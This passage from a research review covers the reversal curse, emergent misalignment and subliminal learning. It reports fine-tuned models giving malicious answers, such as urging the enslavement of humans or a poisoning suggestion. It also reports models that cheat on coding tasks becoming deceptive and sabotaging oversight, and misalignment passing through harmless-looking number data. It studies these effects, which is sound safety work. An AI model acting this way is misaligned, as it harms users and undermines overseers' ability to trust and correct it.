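Most earlier fixes gave the model some practice in the missing direction. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained on each text twice, once normally and once in reverse with names kept intact. They argue that the curse persists even after trillions of tokens because most facts are rare, as Zipf's law describes, and a rare fact may appear in only one order. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model trained to fill in missing text, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%.

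Masked diffusion models apply the same idea to generating text. They are trained to predict randomly hidden tokens from the text on both sides. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned two masked diffusion models and three left-to-right models on facts stated in one direction. The table gives their accuracy on the reverse questions. T-REx is a dataset of general facts.

| Model | Type | Trained on parent to child | Trained on child to parent | T-REx |
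|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | Masked diffusion | 48.3% | 43.7% | 81.5% |
| Dream 7B | Masked diffusion | 50.0% | 54.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Left to right | 15.9% | 6.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Left to right | 0.5% | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | Left to right | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Hiding A in "A is B" trains the model to predict A from B. But the reverse question puts the blank after B instead of before it, so the training objective does not fully explain the success. In a one-layer model, Jeon and colleagues show that B contributes

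α · Y(A, B)

to the score for A. Here α is the attention on B, and Y(A, B) is the entry for predicting A from B. If the model uses position only to compute attention, this entry is the same in both orders. Forward training then strengthens the very entry that left-to-right training leaves at zero.

They tested this by changing how one-layer models represent position. With sequences of ten tokens, reverse accuracy was 11.5% when the model added position to the token vectors. It was 43.1% with rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys, and 99.8% with ALiBi, which only adjusts attention scores according to the distance between tokens. The theory does not predict how accurate a deep model will be, but LLaDA and Dream showed the same signs of shared storage.

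### One fact or two

A model that answers in both directions may still not have learned a single fact that covers both. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to fill in blanks but never hid the name that comes first in a fact, so the models never had to predict it. Reverse accuracy on the invented celebrities fell from 86.4% to 0% for a BERT model, which reads in both directions, and from 45.0% to 0% for a left-to-right model trained with masked text.

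Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the models' internal activations for a fact and its reverse, and found that they were far apart. Given the difference between the activations for two facts, a linear classifier could not reliably distinguish a fact's reverse from some other facts. They conclude that the models probably store a fact and its reverse as two separate entries. These methods could miss a nonlinear connection, but the theory of Jeon and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Hiding B trains Y(B, A) and hiding A trains Y(A, B), so the model learns the two directions separately, even from the same sentence.

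The identity bridge may be an exception. In Ma and colleagues' theorem, the reverse entry becomes positive even though the model is never trained to predict Alice from Bob. Their experiments do not show whether the Llama model's successes come from the same mechanism.

### Sentences that should not be reversed

*Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg, 2025) questions whether models should reverse what they read, because they learn from natural language, where swapping the two sides often changes the meaning. "A mental illness is the same as a physical illness" means something quite different from "A physical illness is the same as a mental illness". Similarly, "night and day" suggests a contrast, while "day and night" suggests something relentless.

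This is a good objection to the slogan "A is B, so B is A", but a weaker one to the experiments. Weissweiler and colleagues accept that truly symmetric knowledge should perhaps be reversible. Jeon and colleagues reply that the slogan is shorthand, and that a proper test uses a relation with a valid inverse, such as parent and child. Each description that Berglund and colleagues invented referred to one person, so the reverse question also had a definite answer. The objection does explain why a fix for the reversal curse should not make models reverse every sentence.

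Despite the reversal curse, models can also learn more than their training data state directly. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes later work in which models fine-tuned on examples of insecure code could report "The code I write is insecure", and in which narrow fine-tuning broadly changed a model's character.

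## Emergent misalignment: how narrow fine-tuning changes a model broadly

Fine-tuning a language model to write insecure code can make it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and others reported this in February 2025 and named it emergent misalignment. *Nature* published a version of their paper in January 2026.

### An accidental discovery

Betley and Evans work at Truthful AI, a nonprofit that aims to make AI safer. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the group was studying whether models can describe traits of their own that no training example states. After the group fine-tuned a model on risky choices, such as taking a 50% chance of $100 over a guaranteed $50, it described its approach to decisions as "bold". The group then wanted to know whether a model could detect its own misalignment.

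Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 simple coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the answer didn't mention. When they asked the model to rate the security of its code out of 100, it answered 15. It rated its own alignment at 40, which led them to look for signs of real misalignment. The model refused to give them a recipe for napalm, but in response to harmless questions it wrote that AIs should enslave humans and suggested that a user who was tired of her husband give him muffins containing antifreeze. Betley, one of the researchers, said they made the discovery entirely by accident.

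The researchers had another model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and was reasonably coherent. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and about 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. The original GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0% of the time on the eight questions, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

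The effect was weaker in GPT-3.5 Turbo and appeared in GPT-4o mini only when the researchers asked for code. It was considerably stronger in the newer GPT-4.1. The group also found it in open models, including Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* mentions along with GPT-4o.

### The security class and other controls

Evans described several comparisons in a 2025 talk, *Emergent Misalignment*. The table gives the results on neutral questions.

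| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with the flaw not mentioned | Frequent |
| Secure code | Almost none |
| Insecure code that the user requests for a legitimate reason, such as a security class | Almost none |
| Compliant answers to harmful requests | Almost none |
| Insecure code only when a trigger is present | Only with the trigger |

The security class is the most informative control because the code is the same but the user has asked for the flaw, so the assistant isn't deceiving anyone. Comparison with the model trained on compliant answers shows that emergent misalignment differs from ordinary jailbreaking, in which a model stops refusing harmful requests. The insecure-code model still refused most of them.

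The effect also occurred in base models, which have not been trained as assistants, but only when the questions resembled the coding prompts. Questions in that format made the effect stronger in every model. Misalignment and the rate of insecure code both rose gradually during training.

### Why training does not stop at code

A model that wrote bad code and remained helpful on every other subject would fit all 6,000 examples equally well, so something other than fit to the data must favour the broad change. According to Nature Asia (2026), the journal version suggests that training bad behaviour on one task reinforces it on others, but does not establish how it spreads.

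Evans argues that an aligned assistant would be unlikely to write such code, while a malicious one would write it more often. Each training step can therefore make the insecure code more likely by making the assistant slightly more malicious in general. Making it malicious only when coding would have the same effect, but no training example rewards the model for staying aligned elsewhere. The trigger experiment supports this explanation, since a model can learn to misbehave only under certain conditions if the data include good behaviour under others.

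A rough analogy is a reader who judges a programmer's character from their code. Suppose the reader believes that 1 programmer in 1,000 is malicious, and that malicious programmers hide a flaw in 50% of their programs, while honest programmers leave a flaw in 1% of theirs. The probability that the programmer is malicious is about 5% after one flawed program, 71% after two and 99% after three. But if the client asked for the flaws, honest programmers would include them as often as malicious ones, and the reader would learn nothing about the programmer's character.

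The main alternative explanation is that the broad change is a by-product of optimisation. Some weight changes that fit the new data would also affect unrelated behaviour, without a shared representation of character linking the two.

The broad solution may also be easier to reach in training than the narrow one. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Anna Soligo and others that reached this conclusion from measures of efficiency and stability, an argument similar to the efficiency explanation of grokking. Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with different step-size schedules, including ones that raised and lowered the step size in cycles. No schedule produced a clearly better-aligned model with the same or lower training loss. This is only weak evidence that narrow solutions are hard to find, because they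 varied only the schedule and used one model and one dataset.

### A "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o

If fine-tuning strengthens a character that the model can already represent, researchers should be able to find that character in the activations. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for it with a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text. They first fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance. All the datasets caused broad misalignment, and subtly wrong advice caused slightly more than obviously wrong advice.

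The autoencoder had 2.1 million features. Wang and colleagues selected the 1,000 whose activation rose most after fine-tuning and tested the effect of adding each one to the original model. They called one of the most effective features the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. It was active in every misaligned model they examined.

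The effect did not depend on safety training, since a version of GPT-4o without it also became misaligned. It also appeared when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written answer, so they inferred that training probably draws on a representation the model already has. References to a persona, such as a "bad boy", sometimes appeared in o3-mini's written reasoning.

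Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but they did not become broadly misaligned. For models trained on insecure code, further training on about 200 benign examples was enough to suppress the misalignment.

Steering shows that the feature can cause misaligned answers. It is weaker evidence that fine-tuning causes misalignment through this feature, because the researchers chose the feature by studying models that were already misaligned.

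### Removing a persona during fine-tuning

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, July 2026) identified the persona before any harmful fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote answers under a neutral instruction, then read each answer twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the same speaker as cautious. Because the words of the answer were identical both times, differences in the residual stream reflected only the description.

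For each of four subject areas, Nadaf kept the four directions that best summarised these differences. The resulting subspaces overlapped 657 times as much as random subspaces would. About 82% of their shared core lay outside a similar core for writing style, so the shared core represented more than tone.

To remove a subspace from an activation h, one subtracts the part of h that lies inside it:

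h′ = h − UUᵀh

The columns of U are perpendicular vectors of length one that span the subspace. For example, removing the direction (1, 0) from the activation (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). Nadaf removed the subspace from the activations at three layers on every pass through the model during fine-tuning, and ran the following comparisons.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace from activations throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% without removal, 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
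| Add the subspace to the model that was never fine-tuned | Up to 45.4% | None with a random vector of the same size |
| Remove the subspace from the weight gradient during fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% with the full gradient |
| Remove the subspace from activations only after fine-tuning | 36% fewer | No reduction with a random subspace |

When Nadaf added the subspace at increasing strengths, the rate rose from 0.3% to 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, while at least 98% of the answers remained coherent. At higher strengths, the model's answers became incoherent.

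Projecting the weight gradient stops the weights from changing along the persona directions, but other weight changes can still shift the model's activations along those directions. The two experiments trained different parts of the network, so their results are not exactly comparable.

These results are strong evidence that the subspace matters for the misalignment to form, at least in this model, but they do not show exactly what the intervention removed. The model also stopped giving the bad advice it was training on, and its score for that task fell from 0.902 to 0, so the intervention may have removed the ability to represent any bad character instead of only blocking the spread of misalignment from one subject to others. Nadaf also extracted the subspace from a model already trained as an assistant, so the subspace may not come from pretraining.

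The security-class control did not replicate well in this model. The first training step on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on the same code with an educational purpose, which fits Evans's explanation. But after training, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version.

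Steering a model away from a persona during fine-tuning is also riskier than removing the persona. Nadaf cites an experiment by Lyndon Drake and Zandi Eberstadt in which such steering raised a 7-billion-parameter model's misalignment from 24% to 51%. They suggest that training had compensated for the steering.

### The case for ordinary generalisation

In August 2026, Li, Dai and colleagues argued in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that talk of an evil persona makes the effect sound stranger than it is. Models usually generalise more to inputs that resemble their training data, and misalignment may spread the same way.

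To test this, they took 822 prompts from real chatbot users and measured how far each lay from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. They then fine-tuned the model and scored its answers for harmfulness. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, so prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that the original model's activations for a prompt explained 20 to 50% of the variation in alignment scores after fine-tuning.

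The figure of −0.73 probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to any one prompt, because Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts. In three of the four datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which gives a model more ways to answer badly. Adding a few random tokens to a prompt often changed the harmfulness score a great deal, and distance did not predict this effect.

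The format of the training data also affected the misalignment rate. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code that returned the same advice, and rewrote insecure code as conversational advice. On average, the misalignment rate was about half as high with the code format as with the conversational format.

They also challenged the idea that all these models share one misalignment direction. In the Olmo model, the directions for bad medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction instead increased it to 15.3%.

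This is a serious problem for the claim that one direction explains every case. Nadaf had found that three fine-tuned models moved in nearly the same direction, but all three had trained on advice. The evidence against personas in general is weaker. Li and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models with models instructed to act evil, and found an average correlation with distance of −0.75 for the first group and −0.08 for the second. But correlations in the second group ranged from −0.66 for Olmo to +0.69 for Gemma, and Olmo's was just as strong when it was instructed as when it was fine-tuned.

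The two explanations are also compatible. A persona could be what generalises, and distance could determine how strongly a prompt brings it out.

### Three fine-tunes and three attention heads

Models with similar directions may still compute their misaligned answers in different ways. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) tested this in October with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. They fine-tuned separate copies on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. They then ranked 368 attention heads by how far each head's output moved the original model towards the misaligned direction.

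Three heads appeared in the top five for all three copies. If the rankings were random and independent, the expected number of such heads would be less than 0.001. Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the original model.

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned before replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
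| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The shared heads were also partly interchangeable across the copies. This suggests a common mechanism, but the final test used only nine prompts, and a few heads do not make up a whole circuit. All three datasets consisted of advice, so the experiment does not resolve Li and colleagues' objection about insecure code.

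### Longer answers and false immunity

Some findings about recovery from misalignment depend on superficial properties of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (July 2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to restore the model's alignment, and it then resisted the second round of risky advice.

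However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched their lengths, the apparent immunity disappeared and the model became misaligned again. They also report that most of the rapid recovery disappeared. They reproduced the original misalignment, so length does not explain it, but researchers should check for such differences before concluding that a little good data repairs a model.

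Rao and colleagues also tested a proposed warning sign, the sudden change of direction that earlier work had found in a LoRA adapter. A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights that researchers train while leaving the original ones fixed. They saw the sudden change in the first round of training but not in later ones, even though the model's behaviour changed in those rounds too.

### What counts as a misaligned answer

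Reported misalignment rates depend heavily on how researchers score the answers. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored one set of answers with different judge models and rules for borderline scores. The rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

Borderline scores matter because judges tend to use a few round numbers. Suppose 4 answers out of 100 score 20 for alignment and another 8 score exactly 30. The misalignment rate is 4% if the cutoff is "below 30" and 12% if it is "30 or below".

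Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on data that was odd but harmless. The model gave misaligned answers 5.9% of the time after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 4.5% of the time after training on toilet-themed text. A small effect from harmful data may therefore come partly from the disruption that unusual training data causes in general. These rates are not directly comparable with the 6% for GPT-4o, because the models and scoring methods differ.

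A benchmark from November 2026 uses matched controls to address this problem. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained on good answers to the same prompts, which caused almost no misalignment. They measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and excluded questions on the subject of the training data. For each behaviour, they calculated

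shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

An increase from 50% to 70%, for example, gives a shift of 0.4. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B and had no clear relationship to model size, which does not support the early suggestion that larger models are more vulnerable. The result for Qwen3.8-27B may be weak evidence of resistance, because the adapter could change the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers. Each combination of model and dataset also had only one training run.

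Domingues and colleagues found that the insecure-code dataset averaged 0.00 across the eight models on the original eight questions, but it still shifted discrimination by 0.18. Those questions can therefore miss real changes, and GPT-4o's striking answers are not typical of how insecure code affects open models.

Scores on the original eight questions tracked the overall size of the change well, with a rank correlation of 0.84 across all 104 fine-tuned models. They were much less informative about which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of models with identical scores, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, most often deception.

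## Subliminal learning: how traits pass through unrelated data

In July 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and others reported that a language model can acquire a trait from data that seem unrelated to it, if another model with that trait wrote the data. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published a version of their paper in 2026. By contrast, the data that cause emergent misalignment contain something bad, such as a security flaw or harmful advice. The group included Jan Betley and Owain Evans, who had found emergent misalignment, and Jacob Hilton, who had co-written the paper on scaling laws for overoptimization.

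The finding concerns distillation, in which developers train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. They often do this to pass a strong model's abilities to one that is cheaper to run. The worry is that a student could inherit a teacher's misalignment from a dataset that looks harmless.

### Owls and number sequences

In the main experiment, the teacher is an ordinary model with an added instruction such as "You love owls". Researchers ask it to continue short lists of numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a teacher told it loves owls received 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711 and continued with 654, 823, 571, 298 and 436. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. The student, a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, trains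 on the remaining lists. The researchers then ask it to name its favourite animal.

Cloud and others found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and for a few animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. Code and written reasoning could also carry a trait. The rates depend heavily on how researchers train the student. Feng and colleagues trained a student on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher. It named the cat 3% of the time when they trained all its weights, and 87% of the time when they trained only a very small LoRA adapter. Misalignment can also pass through numbers. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a student on number lists from a malicious teacher, and about 30% of the student's answers were then misaligned.

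Researchers usually compare these students with controls trained on numbers from the same model without the trait, since training on numbers might change a model's preferences. Cloud and others found that other language models could not identify the trait by reading the lists. Shuffling the numbers across all the answers sharply reduced the transfer, which suggested that the signal was in the sequences rather than in a few particular numbers. Transfer also mostly failed when the teacher and student came from different base models.

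### Learning digits from noise

Cloud and others also reproduced the effect in a small image classifier, which is easier to study. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated this experiment with 100 random seeds. Their network had one output for each of the ten handwritten digits and three auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student started from the same random initial weights as the teacher and learned to match the teacher's three auxiliary outputs on images of random noise.

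The student's training data contained no digits or labels, but it classified 55% of real digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. The auxiliary outputs carry information about digits because they depend on the same hidden layers as the digit outputs. When the teacher learns digits, those layers change, which also changes the auxiliary outputs it produces for noise.

### The shared-initialization theorem

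A theorem by Cloud and others helps explain these results. Suppose the teacher and student start from the same weights, and the teacher takes one small gradient step to reduce some loss, such as its error on digits. If the student then takes a small step towards the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, the same loss does not rise for the student, to a first approximation.

Let g be the gradient of the teacher's loss at the shared starting weights. The teacher's step, of size ε, is

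Δ_T = −εg

Let J be the table of slopes that gives the effect of each weight on each output the student will imitate. The teacher's step changes those outputs by about JΔ_T. A student that reduces its squared distance from the new outputs, with step size η, takes the step

Δ_S = ηJᵀJΔ_T

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, describe this expression as the core of the theorem. The inner product of the two steps is

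Δ_S · Δ_T = η‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

which cannot be negative because it is a sum of squares times a positive number. The first-order change in the teacher's loss is g · Δ_S, or −(η/ε)‖JΔ_T‖², so it cannot be positive.

For example, suppose a model has two weights and the teacher raises only the first, by 0.1. The student imitates one output, which has a slope of 1 in the first weight and 3 in the second. The teacher's step raises that output by 0.1. With η = 0.1, the student raises its weights by 0.01 and 0.03. Most of its change is in the weight that the teacher did not change, but its first weight still moves in the teacher's direction. If the output did not depend on the first weight, the student's weights would not change.

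The theorem leaves out a good deal. It allows an effect of zero and covers only one small step by each model. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, while the owl-loving teacher differs from its student only by an instruction. (Teachers fine-tuned to have the trait can pass it on as well.)

Kitkana and Arora tested whether the alignment lasts beyond the first step. The gradients for matching the auxiliary outputs and for recognising digits pointed in broadly the same direction at 78% of steps, though their average cosine similarity was only 0.0075. When they removed the shared component at each step, accuracy on digits fell to 10%, while the student matched the auxiliary outputs as well as before. A very weak alignment can therefore have a large effect if it persists over many steps.

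Zhang and Chen found two ways transfer can fail even when the teacher and student start from the same weights. If the teacher moves too far from those weights, the approximation breaks down and the student learns less. The teacher's outputs may also contain too little information about the trait. The researchers taught small convolutional networks to confuse trousers with sandals while still classifying digits correctly. Students that imitated only the digit outputs picked up essentially none of the confusion.

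### Transfer between different models

The early failures across base models suggested that the teacher and student might need to share a starting point. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this in October in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using small open models whose training histories are known. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal and trained students on numbers the teachers generated. They then counted the students that gave the animal a higher probability than any control did. The last column shows the median gain among those students.

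| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and corpus | 37% | 2.5 |
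| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo (different architectures) | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row shows more transfer than chance would produce, so subliminal learning does not require shared starting weights, data order, corpus, size or architecture. This is compatible with the theorem, which gives only a sufficient condition for the student's first step not to oppose the teacher's. If the starting weights differ, the inner product in the proof is no longer a sum of squares, so it can be positive, negative or zero. Two models trained on similar text may have learned some of the same associations between numbers and animals. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, call a shared start a strict prerequisite, but their experiments used the digit classifier, where the untrained student has no such associations.

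The cross-model effects are real but mostly small. In Pythia, the strongest effects often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, although OLMo students suffered little damage. Tang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's probabilities for the next token instead of on written numbers, and a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Some of this transfer was fairly direct, because the probabilities can include the word "bear". In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, transfer from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one almost vanished when the researchers excluded animal names.

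They also revised the conclusion from the shuffling test, finding that how much of the signal lies in the order of the numbers varies between models. When they replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only how often the teacher put each number first in a list, 40 to 92% of the transfer between copies of the same model survived in Pythia, compared with 5 to 36% in OLMo.

### Accidental links and related traits

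*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the instruction to like an animal acts much like a single vector added to the teacher's residual stream, and that the student learns a similar vector from the teacher's numbers. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all of the effect. The explanation also predicts which traits will transfer. For four of 16 animals, adding the vector directly to the original model did not make it prefer the animal, and those preferences did not transfer to the student either.

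Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether the link between a trait and the numbers depends on what the numbers mean. A cat-loving model might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives, or the link might be an accident of the weights, which a copy of the model would share. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. The gain in preference grew by a factor of 1.9 in a Gemma model and 1.3 in a Llama model, whereas noise should have weakened the signal if meaning carried it.

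This is good evidence that accidental links contribute to the transfer, but Hadley and Gultepe acknowledge that it does not prove these links are the only cause. They also argue that transfer requires the teacher and student to share a starting point, which Tang and colleagues' results contradict. They disagree with Blank and colleagues as well. Students of teachers steered with a vector learned to imitate that vector, but students of teachers given an instruction did not. The two research teams used different models and measured the vectors differently, so the disagreement remains open.

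Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that similar traits often leave similar signals, which there would be no reason to expect if the links were wholly accidental. A teacher that liked emerald could raise a student's probability of answering "green" more than its probability of answering "emerald". Across 900 tests with 30 possible answers each, some other answer gained more than the teacher's trait 75% of the time. The teacher's trait came first in the other 25%, about seven times as often as it would if the gains were random.

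The two findings can both be right. The link from a vector to particular numbers may be accidental, while the vectors for emerald and green are similar because the colours are related. A student that recovers the emerald vector only roughly would then also come to favour green. In support of this, Zhao and Zhong found that adding a teacher's vector to the untrained student helped predict which answers would become more likely, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.81 across pairs that all shared a base model.

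### Whether the effect depends on LoRA

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* reported that transfer was strongest at intermediate adapter ranks and disappeared when all the weights were trained. The rank is the number of independent directions in which an adapter can change each weight matrix. Feng and colleagues traced the peak at intermediate ranks to the choice of learning rate. When they tuned it separately for each rank, transfer fell steadily as the rank rose. Penalties on large weight changes and more unique examples both increased transfer in high-rank adapters. The researchers suggest that all of these changes favour simpler solutions, which may express the hidden trait more strongly. The effect of the penalties is a concern for safety because one proposed way to prevent emergent misalignment is to penalise moving away from the original model.

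Full fine-tuning can also transmit a trait. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) showed this in *Subliminal Steering* with teachers steered by a trained vector, and Tang and colleagues showed it in a small Pythia model. Calling the effect a LoRA artifact therefore overstates the case, but the effect is fragile. When the teacher got its trait from an instruction, Morgulis and Hewitt found clear transfer in only one of four open models. Transfer can also depend on the system prompt. In one test from *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, a student mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% without it.

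### Traits in a judge's scores

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained a student without any text from a teacher. The student wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and a judge that preferred one animal scored each list. These scores were the reward in reinforcement learning. Kim and Choi also trained a second student with a judge that preferred a different animal, to separate the effect of the preference from other effects of training.

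They ran 48 versions of the experiment and excluded two that had too few valid lists. In 17 of the other 46, the student's preferences moved detectably towards the judge's animal. Transfer disappeared when they removed only the difference between the two judges' scores, which is strong evidence that the scores carried the trait. The effects were small. A typical one changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%, and the students' choices of animal hardly changed.

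The judges of invented words favoured strings that shared letters with their animal's name, so this signal was less hidden than it first appears. The judges of numbers differed in how strongly they favoured large numbers, and these differences mostly persisted when "hate" replaced "love" in the instruction. Most judges were copies of the student's base model, and Kim and Choi detected no transfer from judges of the other model family. That result does not conflict with the weak cross-model transfer that Tang and colleagues found, because a single score per list carries much less information than the list itself.

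### What distillation transfers

Researchers already knew that a teacher's outputs contain more than correct answers. In 2015, Geoffrey Hinton and others described the "dark knowledge" that a student can gain from a teacher's full set of probabilities. Morgulis and Hewitt identify a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and others as the clearest precursor of subliminal learning. In that study, a student learned to classify ordinary images by training on images that were altered to fool its teacher and labelled with the teacher's mistakes.

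In subliminal learning, a model can acquire a trait from data unrelated to that trait, and the effect depends on which model is trained on the data. The same list of numbers can make one model favour owls and leave another almost unchanged. Developers therefore need to know which model produced a dataset, as well as inspect its content. Using a student with a different base model from the teacher's reduces the risk but does not eliminate it, especially when the data are richer than numbers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes traits that transfer to different models through preference data that a teacher selects instead of writing.

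Removing suspicious examples one at a time may not work well either. Liu and colleagues scored each example by how much the teacher's instruction raised its likelihood. The correlation between this score and the effect of a single training step was only 0.05 to 0.27. When they grouped examples by score and trained a student on each group for 200 steps, the correlation was 0.77 to 0.85. Averaging over groups explains some of the increase, but the result is consistent with a signal that builds up across many examples that each look harmless.

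Liu and colleagues had more success by limiting how far the student could move in the direction of the trait during training. This reduced misaligned answers from about 30% to 6% with little loss on the main task. But the method requires knowing which trait to look for, and a developer worried about a hidden trait usually doesn't know what it is.

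## Whether safety aims lead to questions others would not ask

Nobody can observe how machine learning would have developed without AI safety researchers, so any answer about whether others would have asked the same questions is partly guesswork. The best evidence is how close other researchers came to each finding and what they were trying to do at the time.

### Where each finding came from

The table grades each finding by whether safety researchers asked the question, explained a known effect or developed an existing idea.

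| Finding and who asked | Grade | Stated reason | Nearest earlier work | Were others close? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition (Elhage and colleagues) | Developed | A full list of features would help rule out deception | Word-sense vectors and compressed sensing | The idea was already known |
| Mechanism of grokking (Nanda and colleagues) | Explained | Predicting sudden changes such as reward hacking | Power and colleagues' report of the effect | Yes, within months |
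| Induction heads (Olsson and colleagues) | Asked | In-context learning changes behaviour after training | Studies of single attention heads | No clear rival |
| Overoptimization laws (Gao and colleagues) | Developed | Goodhart's law could misalign future systems | Stiennon and colleagues' results with human labellers | Partly |
| Reversal curse (Berglund and colleagues) | Asked, indirectly | Whether a model could use facts about a safety test | Grosse and others' study of training documents | Yes, within days |
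| Emergent misalignment (Betley, Evans and others) | Asked, indirectly | Whether a model can detect its own misalignment | Studies in which fine-tuning weakened refusals | Partly, within weeks |
| Subliminal learning (Cloud and others) | Asked | Distillation could pass on misalignment | Ilyas and others' mislabelled images | No clear rival |

Two of the rival papers had no stated safety aim. Allen-Zhu and Li reported the reversal curse a few days after Berglund and colleagues, so safety research sped up that result very little. In January 2023, the same month Nanda and colleagues posted their grokking paper, the physicist Andrey Gromov published exact weights, built from cosines, that let a small network do modular addition. Nanda had described the mechanism online the previous August, but Gromov evidently had reasons other than safety to look for it.

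The other near misses came from within safety research. In April 2022, Anthropic researchers training an assistant on human feedback reported that its reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence, which Gao and colleagues later used in their formulas. In February 2025, shortly before the report of emergent misalignment, Laurène Vaugrante and others found that models fine-tuned to mislead users on chosen subjects also produced more toxic text.

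The lack of a competing discovery is weaker evidence than it seems that others would not have asked the same question. Once a result is public, anyone who was working towards it will probably cite it and move on, so nobody can tell how long others would have taken to find it.

### Failures that ordinary tests miss

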